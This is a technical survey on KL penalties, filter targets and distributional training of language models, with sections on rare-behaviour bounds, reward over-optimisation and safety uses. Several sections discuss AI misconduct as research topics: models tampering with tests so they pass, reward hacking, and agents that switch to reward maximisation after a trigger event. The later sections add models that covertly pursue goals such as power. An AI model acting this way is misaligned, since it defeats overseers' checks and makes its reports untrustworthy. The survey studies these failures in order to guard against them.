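Kim and colleagues compared this training with asking for the word in the prompt, which takes much less compute to get a better proposal. Prompting raised the pass rate without any training, but the texts that passed were far from the target. They were less varied and tended to use "amazing" near the beginning. Prompting did work well as a starting point for training. Fine-tuning first on passing texts from 10,000 prompted samples let the distributional policy gradient skip its slow early phase, in which hardly any sample passes. Supervised training on filtered samples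 from the base model stalled earlier than either version of the distributional method.

### Agents with closed weights

Masking and weight correction need the model's next-token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide. Rejection sampling needs only finished texts, so it works with any model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) shows that sequential Monte Carlo can also work without these probabilities, and applies it to agents that take many steps in an environment.

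Their target is the reward-tilted one, with whole sequences of actions and observations in place of texts. If the unmodified agent generates the steps, its probabilities appear in both the target and the proposal and cancel, so that the weights depend only on rewards. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β), where the reward is everything the agent would collect from state s onwards. After each step, the weight of a run is multiplied by

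exp( V(new state) − V(old state) + r(old state)/β )

A run therefore gains weight when its prospects look better than they did one step earlier. V serves as the twist, and for a yes-or-no reward and small β it is essentially log h plus a constant.

Nobody can compute V exactly, so Hwang and colleagues let the agent attempt the task many times and train a small separate model to predict future reward from the current state. They then run N copies of the agent in parallel and, at a few chosen steps, drop copies with low weight and duplicate those with high weight. Errors in the learned V waste computation, but they need not change the result in the limit of large N, because the predictions cancel over a whole run if the last step uses the actual reward.

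On simulated online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, the method beat prompting. With enough parallel copies, it also beat GRPO, which requires access to the model's weights. These results are evidence about the method's performance more than about whether it samples from the target distribution, because Hwang and colleagues keep only the single best run, which favours high reward more strongly than the target does. They also train the small model to predict the plain average of future rewards, which is simpler than the V in the formula and performed about as well in tests.

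Duplicating a run requires duplicating its environment. This is easy in a simulated shop, but an agent that has paid for something or sent an email cannot resume from an earlier state.

### When training pays for itself

Training has a cost at the start and saves draws on every later output, so whether it pays depends mainly on the pass rate and on how many outputs are needed. If training uses T samples and raises the pass rate from Z to s, it breaks even after

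T / (1/Z − 1/s)

outputs. The table applies this to three experiments. It counts only generated texts and leaves out the cost of updating the model, which would raise the break-even points.

| Task | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Training samples | Outputs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text containing "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 800,000 | about 1,850 |
| Story with a happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 1.5 million | about 7,600 |
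| Python function from nothing | 56% | at most 100% | 512,000 | at least 650,000 |

Even in 2021, then, training a model to write compilable code would have been hard to justify by compute savings alone. Programs from current models fail to compile much less often, and discarding one in ten takes very little extra compute. Training still helps when completions must be quick, or when the checker is too slow or expensive to run on every output.

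Training has an advantage when each prompt is different, because a trained model can apply what it learned to new prompts, while sampling has to start over for every theorem or function. In the Lean experiments, α-DPG made a single attempt much more likely to succeed, but with 256 attempts the base model proved almost as many theorems as the best trained model. Sampling from the base model therefore provides most of the benefit of training if there is a reliable checker and enough compute for many attempts per problem.

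Masking is the option that needs the least compute if a program can judge unfinished texts and the mix of outputs doesn't matter much. It can also be used during training. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the grammar mask during reinforcement learning, so the model can learn to avoid beginnings that the mask would force into a poor ending. It rewards the finished sequence, with a KL penalty toward the original model, so it trains the model toward a different distribution from the filter target.

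When exact proportions matter, such as in estimating how often the base model would do something, filtering is the safest choice if the pass rate is high enough for the sampling budget. For rarer events, a trained proposal with importance weights or quasi-rejection sampling can reach the same target with fewer draws. Filtering also suits requirements that change every week, because a new checker takes effect immediately, while a trained model must be retrained.

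## What does staying close to the base model guarantee?

A small KL to the base model is reasonable evidence that a trained model still writes fluently, varies its answers and keeps its old skills. It guarantees much less, because KL is an average over the model's outputs and can stay low while a few outputs become vastly more likely than before. The filter target limits how much more likely any output can become, but a model trained toward that target can exceed the limit.

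### Two limits on a rare behaviour

Let E be the set of texts that show some unwanted behaviour, such as insulting the user. The filter target multiplies the probability of each passing text by 1/Z and drops the rest, so

p(E) ≤ a(E) / Z

The translation model had a pass rate of Z = 0.006, so 1/Z is about 167. A behaviour found in one base-model output in a million could therefore appear in at most one output in 6,000 under the target. It would reach that rate only if every text that shows it passes the checker. The same limit applies to the exact reward-tilted target for a yes-or-no checker, at every β.

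Suppose instead that we know only a model's KL to the base model, and that this is 5.1 nats, the same as the filter target's −log Z. Write ε for the behaviour's probability under the base model and q for its probability under the trained one. Sorting texts into two groups, with and without the behaviour, cannot increase the divergence, so

KL(π‖a) ≥ q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

When ε is one in a million, the right-hand side reaches 5.1 nats at a q of about 0.42. A model with this KL could therefore insult the user 42% of the time, if its non-insulting texts kept the same relative proportions as in the base model. A KL of 0.5 nats still allows insults 5% of the time, and a KL of 13.8 nats (log 1,000,000) or more allows insults every time.

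The two distributions have the same average log ratio to the base model but very different extremes. The log ratio is 5.1 for every text the filter target produces. For the other model, it is about 13 for insults and slightly negative for everything else.

Knowing the pass rate as well helps a great deal, but only when the KL is very near its minimum. A model that always passes at the minimum KL must be the filter target. The model in the earlier example, which always passes at a KL of 8 nats, was 2.9 nats from that target. By the same calculation, a behaviour that starts at one in 6,000 could then occur up to 41% of the time.

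The 1/Z limit applies separately to each prompt, so on a prompt where only one answer in 10,000 passes, a behaviour can become 10,000 times likelier. The limit also does not restrict how much rarer a behaviour can become, so a common behaviour can disappear. For example, if the base model includes a safety warning in 99% of its texts and Z = 0.006, the target could consist entirely of texts from the 1% without a warning.

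### From the target to a trained model

Distributional policy gradients lower the forward KL, which is a poor safeguard against behaviour the target lacks. A model with forward KL D can still show such behaviour with probability up to 1 − exp(−D). In the "amazing" experiment by Kim and colleagues, the trained and filtered output was 0.63 nats from the target, which puts this limit at 47%. Nothing suggests that the model showed such behaviour, but the divergence alone does not rule it out. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would require a D of about 0.001 nats, far below anything in the experiments described so far.

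Sampling methods can keep the guarantee, and filtering the base model's outputs keeps it exactly. Quasi-rejection sampling produces each text with probability proportional to min(P(x), c q(x)), which never exceeds P(x). No text therefore becomes more than 1/Z′ times as likely as under the base model, where Z′ is c times the share of draws kept. In the earlier example with c = 0.8, Z′ is 0.48 and the limit is 2.08, compared with 2 for the exact target. A user can estimate Z′ from the draws.

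A small KL rules out some failures. A model that always writes the same text x has a KL of −log a(x), which is 69 nats for a 100-token text if each token had probability one half. A KL of a few nats therefore excludes collapse onto one ordinary long text. A small KL is weaker evidence of fluency, since the model in the 2022 code experiment repeated variable names endlessly under a penalty with a target KL of only 6 nats.

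### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

*A Comedy of Estimators* traces the KL penalty in sequence models to a 2017 proposal for retaining what a model had learned in pretraining. With reward models learned from human preferences, the penalty also serves to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, so the true score of every output was known, and policies were optimised against other, imperfect reward models. If d is the square root of the KL to the initial model, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows the curve

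R(d) = d (A − B log d)

where A and B depend on the imperfect reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(A/B). By this formula, a model whose KL is about 7.4 times that at the peak is no better than when it started.

At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's imperfect score but did not measurably improve its gold score. In that setup, the penalty worked much like stopping training earlier. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

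The same curve fits newer methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true score and found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. Such methods easily exploit answer length, but correcting for it did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

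Recent results on reasoning are similar. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty, and a KL penalty only slowed the resulting collapse. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed training from the best checkpoint of a run that had begun to deteriorate and tried several weights β for a penalty on moving away from that checkpoint. No weight kept training stable while still improving the model. With β = 1 the model stopped learning, and with the other values it still lost some of its useful lines of reasoning.

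### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely for some kinds of reward error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They split the reward into a true value V and an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

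If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve any average reward with a KL as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t. The average reward then rises by roughly c or more. If F(t) is the base model's probability of scoring above t, the KL is about

(c/t) log( (c/t) / F(t) )

Take c = 10 and a heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³.

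| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL to the base model (nats) | Average of π/a over outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With an exponential tail, F(t) = exp(−t), the KL would stay near 10 nats no matter how high the threshold. When the true value has a light tail, a KL near zero also keeps its average close to the base model's, so almost all of the extra reward is error.

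By contrast, if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty provably raises the true value without bound. This is mainly because of independence. The reward-tilted target multiplies each text's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which splits into one factor for V and another for X, so the error cannot prevent the target from favouring higher true value.

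Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality. In their counterexample, the true value V has a standard normal distribution, and the error is large but averages zero when V is between −1 and 1, and is absent otherwise. Selecting ever higher scores then mostly selects mediocre answers with large positive errors. They give the limiting true value as 0, whereas a direct calculation gives 1, but in both cases the true value stops rising. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why the 2022 experiments showed over-optimisation even though open reward models appear to have light tails.

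The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Their scores on random or model-written text looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case. A search for adversarial inputs found some that scored high, but producing the highest-scoring one in 1% of outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the base model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse inputs.

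The theorem also shows only that bad low-KL policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the algorithm. A bounded reward, such as the output of any yes-or-no checker, avoids the problem altogether. But bounding a reward can do harm where extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading agent that would learn to ignore huge gains and losses.

### Penalising the ratio itself

In the table above, the KL shrinks while the average ratio π/a explodes. That average equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for penalising it instead. Write C for the average. A reward model learned from the base model's outputs is accurate on average over those outputs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality carries this accuracy over to the trained model:

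average error under π ≤ √( C × mean squared error under a )

For the filter target, C is 1/Z. If C is 167 and the reward model's root-mean-square error on base-model texts is 0.1, its average error on texts from the target is at most 0.1 × √167 ≈ 1.3. By the same inequality, if a rare behaviour E has probability a(E) under the base model, its probability under the target is at most √(C a(E)).

| What we know about the model | Most often a one-in-a-million behaviour can occur |
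|---|---|
| It is the exact filter target with Z = 0.006 | 0.017% |
| Its average π/a is at most 167 | 1.3% |
| Its KL to the base model is at most 5.1 nats | 42% |

Their algorithm changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method for training on preference pairs. With the new penalty, the amount of preference data needed for a good result depends on the C of whichever good policy one hopes to match, whereas with the usual KL penalty it can depend on the largest C among all the policies the model could represent.

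The proof assumes that the answers in a fixed dataset came from the reference model, that rewards are bounded, and that raters choose between two answers with probabilities set by the difference in reward. The paper also proves that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for more general preferences. The guarantee covers only errors due to limited data. If raters consistently prefer flattery, the learned reward will favour flattery, and neither more data nor a different divergence will correct it.

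*Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a chi-squared penalty for agents. The penalty compares how often the trained and base policies reach each situation and take each action there, because a small change in action can lead an agent into an entirely new situation. In five environments, including one for training language models on human feedback, chi-squared penalties prevented reward hacking more effectively than KL penalties.

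Two other approaches drop the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained on the pessimistic one didn't need it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients instead, which outperformed the KL penalty across reward models of varying accuracy. With the most accurate reward model, keeping the KL penalty but resetting the reference model during training worked slightly better than penalising gradients.

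### When the base model is an imitation

So far the base model has served as the standard of acceptable behaviour, but it only approximates the people who wrote its training data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to the base model may not keep a model close to those people.

A small KL divergence from a trained model to the base model does not guarantee a small divergence to the people the base model imitates, because KL does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take some action, but the base model takes it 0.1% of the time out of uncertainty. The divergence from people to the base model is about 0.001 nats, so the base model imitates them very well. A trained model identical to the base model has zero divergence to the base model but infinite divergence to people, because it sometimes takes an action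 they never take.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that averages over every computable prediction rule, giving shorter programs more weight. Any of these rules can be modified to behave as before until some event E first occurs, and then to maximise reward. If the added instruction takes 100 bits, the modified rule has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the original. Both rules make the same predictions until E occurs, so data collected before then cannot lower the modified rule's weight relative to the original. A trained agent can therefore wait for E and then switch permanently to maximising reward, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 69 nats, however long it continues.

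More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest one increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by having the open-weight model Mixtral simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and continuing the silence added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the teacher did this some of the time. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the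 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

The teacher's KL per token was lower in longer conversations than in shorter ones, but the teacher was silent at least as often. KL per token can therefore make a model seem closer to its base than it is.

The theorem's imitator cannot be built, and the experiment does not test the argument's claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence was a simple policy, but its score was not what made it simple. The experiment does support the claim that behaviour can change lastingly within a small KL limit. It also casts doubt on a remark in the paper's introduction that KL keeps very unlikely outcomes very unlikely, since only outcomes that are impossible under the base model are sure to remain so.

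Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the KL to this imitator is at least as large as the KL to the person, so limiting the KL to the imitator also limits the KL to the person. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator. The filter target has the same problem, because its 1/Z limit is relative to the base model's frequencies, even where those are wrong.

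### Restricting only the correct outputs

In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (October 2026), Huang, Yan and colleagues ask what a KL penalty should preserve. They treat reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward as matching a moving target, the current model's distribution over correct answers. An ideal update makes correct answers more likely as a group without changing their relative probabilities. In practice the relative probabilities do change, which the researchers attribute partly to noise.

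Its first result compares the noise in two gradients once the model matches its target. For reverse KL, every sample has a weight of log 1 = 0, so the gradient is zero for every batch. For forward KL, estimated by training on samples from the target, the gradient is zero on average, but each batch still changes the model. Far from the target, the reverse KL gradient can be noisier than the forward KL gradient by an arbitrarily large factor.

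Experiments that train a student model to copy a teacher fit this pattern. With three teachers close to the student, reverse KL beat forward KL by 0.6 to 1.0 points, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. With a distant teacher, one student fell from 15 to 3 points under reverse KL and rose to 47 under forward KL, though another student did about equally well with both. Each result comes from a single run. The noise at the target also comes from the estimator rather than from forward KL itself, since adding a baseline to a distributional policy gradient removes it.

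The second result shows how such noise could reduce variety. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two answers, and a random update moves the split to 60–40 in one direction or the other. The average split is unchanged, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. If the next target is the updated model, nothing corrects the shift, and the entropy losses accumulate. A fixed target, such as the filter target, would correct it.

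The theorem requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along every possible update, and this condition often fails. When a single score controls a choice between two answers, the condition holds only while neither answer's probability exceeds about 82%. Beyond that point, small random changes to the score raise the expected entropy. In the experiments, entropy still declined over long runs, even when every answer received a reward of −1, and baselines that reduced noise slowed the decline in reinforcement learning. Noise therefore looks like one cause of entropy collapse, though the theorem does not show that it is the main one.

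Falling entropy is not always a loss, either. Incorrect answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If correct answers have an entropy of 20 nats and incorrect ones 60, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% lowers the total from about 52 to about 28 nats, even if the mix of correct answers stays the same.

To protect that mix, the paper proposes conditional KL. Ordinary KL to the base model has three parts:

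KL(π‖a) = KL(s‖Z) + s KL(π_pass‖p) + (1 − s) KL(π_fail‖a_fail)

The first term compares the trained model's pass rate s with the base model's pass rate Z, so it penalises the improvement that training seeks. The second term compares the two models' passing texts, and the third compares their failing texts. Conditional KL penalises only KL(π_pass‖p), where the filter target p is the distribution of the base model's passing texts. When a checker reward is combined with this penalty at any positive weight, the unique optimum is the filter target, whereas with ordinary KL the optimum always includes some failing texts.

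The implementation computes log(π/a) for each correct answer in a group, subtracts the average over the group's correct answers, and penalises the difference. It ignores incorrect answers and gives no signal when fewer than two answers are correct.

Huang, Yan and colleagues tested this with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. Conditional KL with a weight of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a weight of 0.3, and its accuracy was higher throughout 20 passes over the data. Training without a penalty did best on problems like those in the training set but collapsed on the hardest test set. The results come from one small model, one seed and only yes-or-no rewards.

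Conditional KL restrains rare behaviour less than ordinary KL does, because it places no limit on texts that fail the constraint. If a model's outputs satisfy the constraint 90% of the time, the other 10% could be anything.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that the KL between the base and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets about other tasks. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. With language models of 3 billion parameters, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

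They also computed the filter target for that task, which is the labelling closest to the original network's outputs among all those that are always correct. Supervised training on this labelling caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This directly supports the filter target, though the task was very simple.

The best predictor was KL(a‖π). The KL to the base model used elsewhere in this report, KL(π‖a), runs in the opposite direction and was almost as good, at 93% in the toy experiment. KL(a‖π) is infinite for an exact filter target, because the target excludes texts that the base model produces, so the proposed law can apply only to trained approximations.

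Later tests found a looser relationship between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and in some cases a larger KL came with less forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, but each estimate used only six models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear relationship for evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random changes to its weights, but none for GRPO. The GRPO runs included a KL penalty, which kept their KL from growing steadily and may have hidden any relationship.

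Very large distances from the base model are a clearer warning sign. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared 48 ways of fine-tuning a model and found that its helpfulness collapsed beyond about 0.3 nats per token. For a 200-token answer, that is 60 nats, far more than needed to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. Staying within the range that preserves a model's general skills therefore puts no useful limit on rare behaviour.

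What the target distribution contains matters as well as its distance from the base model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that shows an old behaviour with probability w and a new one otherwise. If the training data contains only the new behaviour, the forward KL includes the term log(1/(1 − w)), which is smallest when w is zero. Training therefore removes the old behaviour even if the new data never contradicts it. A filter target keeps old behaviour that passes the checker.

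### Who still uses the penalty?

Whether developers use a KL penalty depends largely on the kind of reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most systems trained on human preferences still used one as of 2026. When the reward comes from a checker, several prominent recipes omit the penalty, including *DAPO*, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites four papers that argue for omitting it. A reliable count of how many leading laboratories use the penalty is hard to find.

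*Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty, arguing that the case for removing it applies mainly to models with no earlier supervised fine-tuning. *APO* (2025), which trained models on images and text, found that without the penalty, the model learned to reason faster but later began to decline. With the penalty, reasoning improved less but general skills held up better.

Even where the KL penalty remains, it may not measure distance from the original model. *Scaling Up RL* periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and learning stalls. After several replacements, the model can still be far from the original even if its KL to the current reference is small.

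## Is this a usable lever for safety-relevant behaviour?

Filter targets are a usable way to enforce a requirement that a program can check in the text, especially if the same program also checks each output before anyone relies on it. They help much less if the model can produce bad outputs that pass the check, or if its bad behaviour never appears in the texts the program examines. The published experiments used small models and mild constraints, so the case for using the method in safety work depends more on its mathematics than on experimental results.

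### What an explicit target offers

A designer who writes down the target before training can also examine it then. She can draw texts from the base model, discard those that fail the checker and read the rest, which are exact samples from the filter target. If they include something unwanted, she can fix the checker before training. With only a reward, she would have to train a model to find out what it converges to. In the ethics statement of their paper on Lean proofs, Kruszewski and colleagues encourage developers to be open about their choice of target because this can promote accountability.

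However, the checker is the only half of the formula that is easy to inspect, since it may be just a page of code. The base model is a neural network that people know mainly through its samples, and a few thousand samples won't reveal a behaviour that occurs once in a million samples.

The filter target is also the smallest change to the base model that satisfies the requirement, so it should disturb unrelated abilities as little as possible. It raises the probability of texts that exploit a flaw in the checker only by the same factor, 1/Z, as every other passing text. If the model starts to overproduce these texts, a distributional policy gradient lowers their probability again.

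### Digits, names and religious groups

The 2022 translation experiment by Korbak and colleagues, in which T5-small had to turn number words into digits, shows this most clearly. They used 5,000 English sentences containing number words from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The checker looked for number words from one to nine in the English sentence and accepted the translation if it contained the corresponding digits. It ignored everything else, so a model could pass by writing those digits anywhere.

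The model trained with plain reinforcement learning learned to append digits to its translations, which takes advantage of this loophole. All five examples printed in the paper contain long strings of digits and pass the check, but most keep little of the translation. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, collapsed.

CDPG reached its 70% compliance with almost no loss in BLEU. Its changes were small, such as "6 mois" for "six mois" (six months). The base model occasionally writes "6 mois" but hardly ever ends a sentence with fifty digits. The target multiplies the probability of both by about 167, so "6 mois" becomes common while strings of fifty digits remain rare.

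The missing 30% includes some sensible translations. One of the printed sentences calls Turkey "a particularly thorny question, and one that" had caused much debate. The "one" here is a pronoun, but the checker still requires a 1 in the translation. The CDPG model left it out, so its translation made sense but failed the check. A model that matched the target exactly would have had to include a 1.

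Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty failed on this task, but that is weak evidence against such penalties. By the earlier calculation, the optimal policy at the initial β = 0.2 would have complied about 47% of the time, so training evidently never got near that policy.

In the same paper, Korbak and colleagues trained T5-small to summarise news articles under the earlier named-entity constraint, which forbids names that are not in the article. CDPG was the only method that steadily moved toward the target. Its summaries contained more names and improved on the same measures as in the later *disco* experiment. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the base model had been mentioning too few names.

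Plain reinforcement learning also added names, but many were irrelevant or invented, even though a summary with an invented name should have received no reward. The version of the algorithm that used one constant Z for all articles improved at first, then began to drift away from the target about halfway through training.

Factual accuracy is closer to a real safety concern than digits are, but the constraint covers only part of it. The checker ignores dates and numbers, and it would accept a summary that names the right two companies but reverses who sued whom.

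Go and colleagues tested a distributional constraint on social bias. A classifier scored how favourably GPT-2 wrote about religious groups, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.385 when the prompt mentioned Muslims and 0.568 when it mentioned Christians, so they set 0.568 as the target average for Muslims. After training, the ratio of the Muslim average to the Christian average rose from 0.677 to 0.801, closing a little under two fifths of the gap to parity. They describe the original distribution as already close to the target, so the size of the change is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

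Constraining an average is also a poor way to prevent hostile text. A model could average 0.568 even if a fifth of its texts scored 0.1 and the rest scored 0.685. The exponential form of the target makes hostile texts rarer than before, but excluding them also requires a pointwise constraint.

### When the model can fool the checker

Suppose a base model solves a programming task honestly in 2% of attempts, tampers with the tests in 1%, for example by editing them so that they always pass, and fails in the rest. A checker that only runs the tests accepts 3% of the attempts, and a third of those involve tampering. A perfect training algorithm would therefore raise the model's rate of tampering from 1% to about 33%.

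Filtering leaves the odds of tampering to honest work unchanged, here at 1 to 2. Adding a tampering detector to the checker multiplies these odds by the share of tampering that the detector misses, provided it never rejects honest work. A detector that catches 90% of tampering lowers the odds to 1 to 20, so tampering makes up about 5% of the target.

| Honest solutions in the base model | Tampering in the base model | Tampering in the target | With a detector that catches 90% | With a detector that catches 99% |
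|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

The lower rows matter most for difficult tasks. As a task gets harder, honest solutions become rarer, but editing a test file may stay just as easy. If the base model cannot solve a task, every output that passes the tests does so by tampering.

The detector also can't reveal the tampering it has missed. The only tampering left in the target is of kinds the detector doesn't flag, so it would report a rate of zero on the trained model's outputs, and a second round of filtering would remove nothing. Finding the rest requires a different detector or a person who reads the code.

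Reward maximisation does not limit tampering, since a model that tampers undetected every time earns a perfect reward, but training need not produce such a model. In the idealised case with one adjustable score for each kind of output, reinforcement learning favours whichever passing kind was more common at the start. Without a detector, it would push tampering below a third on the easiest task in the table and above the filtered share on the other two.

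A distributional policy gradient makes a behaviour more common if it occurs less often than the target distribution specifies, and less common if it occurs more often. Suppose that on the easiest task the model always passes the tests but tampers 60% of the time, while the target rate of tampering is 33%. The average weight on tampered outputs is then 0.33/0.6 − 1 ≈ −0.44, so training makes tampering less common even though the tests pass.

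This protection applies only to the extent that the model gets close to its target on each task. A network uses the same parameters for every task, and one trick that works everywhere may be easier to learn than thousands of separate solutions.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found reward hacking at every KL penalty it tried, which suggests that staying close to the base model cannot make up for a poor judge. A filter built on the same judge would repeat its mistakes, though the exact target would keep wrongly accepted outputs at their original odds relative to other accepted outputs. The experiments with distributional policy gradients have not yet tested this on a model that sometimes tampers with its tests. The closest they come is the translation experiment involving digits.

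### Conditioning on what the checker sees

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what text would appear under given circumstances. A prompt conditions the prediction by fixing its first words, and they argue that fine-tuning can condition it too. The filter target is exactly this kind of conditioning, because it is the base model's distribution given that the text passes the filter. They consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. Prediction is a simple goal, so they expect training to be less likely to produce a model that secretly pursues a different one.

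The approach can condition only on observations, not directly on facts. Their example is a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. Requiring the camera to show a diamond doesn't guarantee the diamond is there, because a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens. In the programming example, the observation is that the tests pass, and the fact we care about is that the program works.

Conditioning on an outcome also changes the probabilities the model assigns to the outcome's causes. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about conditions that make an AI the most likely source of the text, because the model would then predict what that AI would write, and the AI might be malicious.

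A small calculation shows how a filter could cause this. Suppose the base model writes one text in 1,000 in the manner of a highly capable AI, and those texts pass the checker 90% of the time. If its other texts pass 1% of the time, the AI-like texts make up about 8% of the target. If the task is so hard that the others pass only 0.01% of the time, the share rises to 90%. The checker selects for competence rather than AI authorship, but it still favours the AI-like texts because they are more likely to pass.

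Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that a model always remains a predictor after fine-tuning. They consider the idea that it does, which they call the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis, plausible but uncertain. A pretrained model must be able to predict people who pursue goals, and training could repurpose that ability so that the model pursues a goal of its own. A network might also store a simple goal, such as gaining power, more easily than a complicated condition, and it could work out from that goal what the training rewards.

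They take some comfort from the proof that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates Bayesian inference. If the result held in practice, they write, such a penalty would be an effective way to keep the model a predictor. But the proof concerns only output probabilities. Two networks can give the same probabilities on every training prompt, yet compute them differently and behave differently on other prompts.

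Another worry is that one reward can fit several conditions. Training for helpfulness might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". An explicit checker reduces the ambiguity by defining which texts pass, but it doesn't determine what a network will infer about the author of those texts.

For graded judgements, Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking people for the probability φ(x) that an output has some yes-or-no property and using log φ(x) as the reward. With β = 1, the reward-tilted target is proportional to a(x)φ(x). This is the base model's distribution conditioned on the property holding, as far as the raters can tell. The sentiment experiment by Go and colleagues raises φ(x) to the tenth power, which amounts to requiring ten independent judges to agree that the output has the property.

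### Violations that survive training

In their ethics statement, Kruszewski and colleagues warn that their method adheres less strictly to the checker to preserve variety. They see little risk in this for theorem proving, where a failed proof does no harm, but more risk when the aim is to make a model follow a policy.

Violating the constraint 1% of the time adds only about 0.01 nats to a model's forward KL, the quantity that training reduces, so removing those last violations would barely lower it. In the "amazing" experiment with *disco*, the wrong mix of texts that satisfied the constraint added far more.

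Divergences closer to reverse KL penalise violations more heavily but make outputs somewhat less varied. That may be a good trade-off for safety. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that mode collapse could even be desirable, because a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes produce statements that no human would make.

The more reliable remedy is to run the checker again when the model is in use and reject any output that fails, as GUARD does. For an agent that sends emails or deletes files, the check has to come before the action. This isn't possible when checking requires a human expert or a long experiment, so nobody catches the violations that remain after training.

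### Searching for the worst outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning also has difficulty with rare failures, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces one. With batches of 250 texts, an output that occurs once in a million appears in about one batch in 4,000. As the model improves, its remaining failures appear in training even less often.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues address this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model q to imitate the main model π at its worst. The target for q is proportional to

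π(x) exp(−γ r(x))

where r is the score from a reward model and γ sets how strongly the target favours low scores. This is a reward-tilted target with the sign reversed, and it moves as π improves. They train q with a method that minimises the forward KL, because q should cover as many kinds of bad output as possible. The main model then moves in the direction

E_π[ (r(x) − baseline) ∇log π(x) ] − c E_bad[ ∇log π(x) ]

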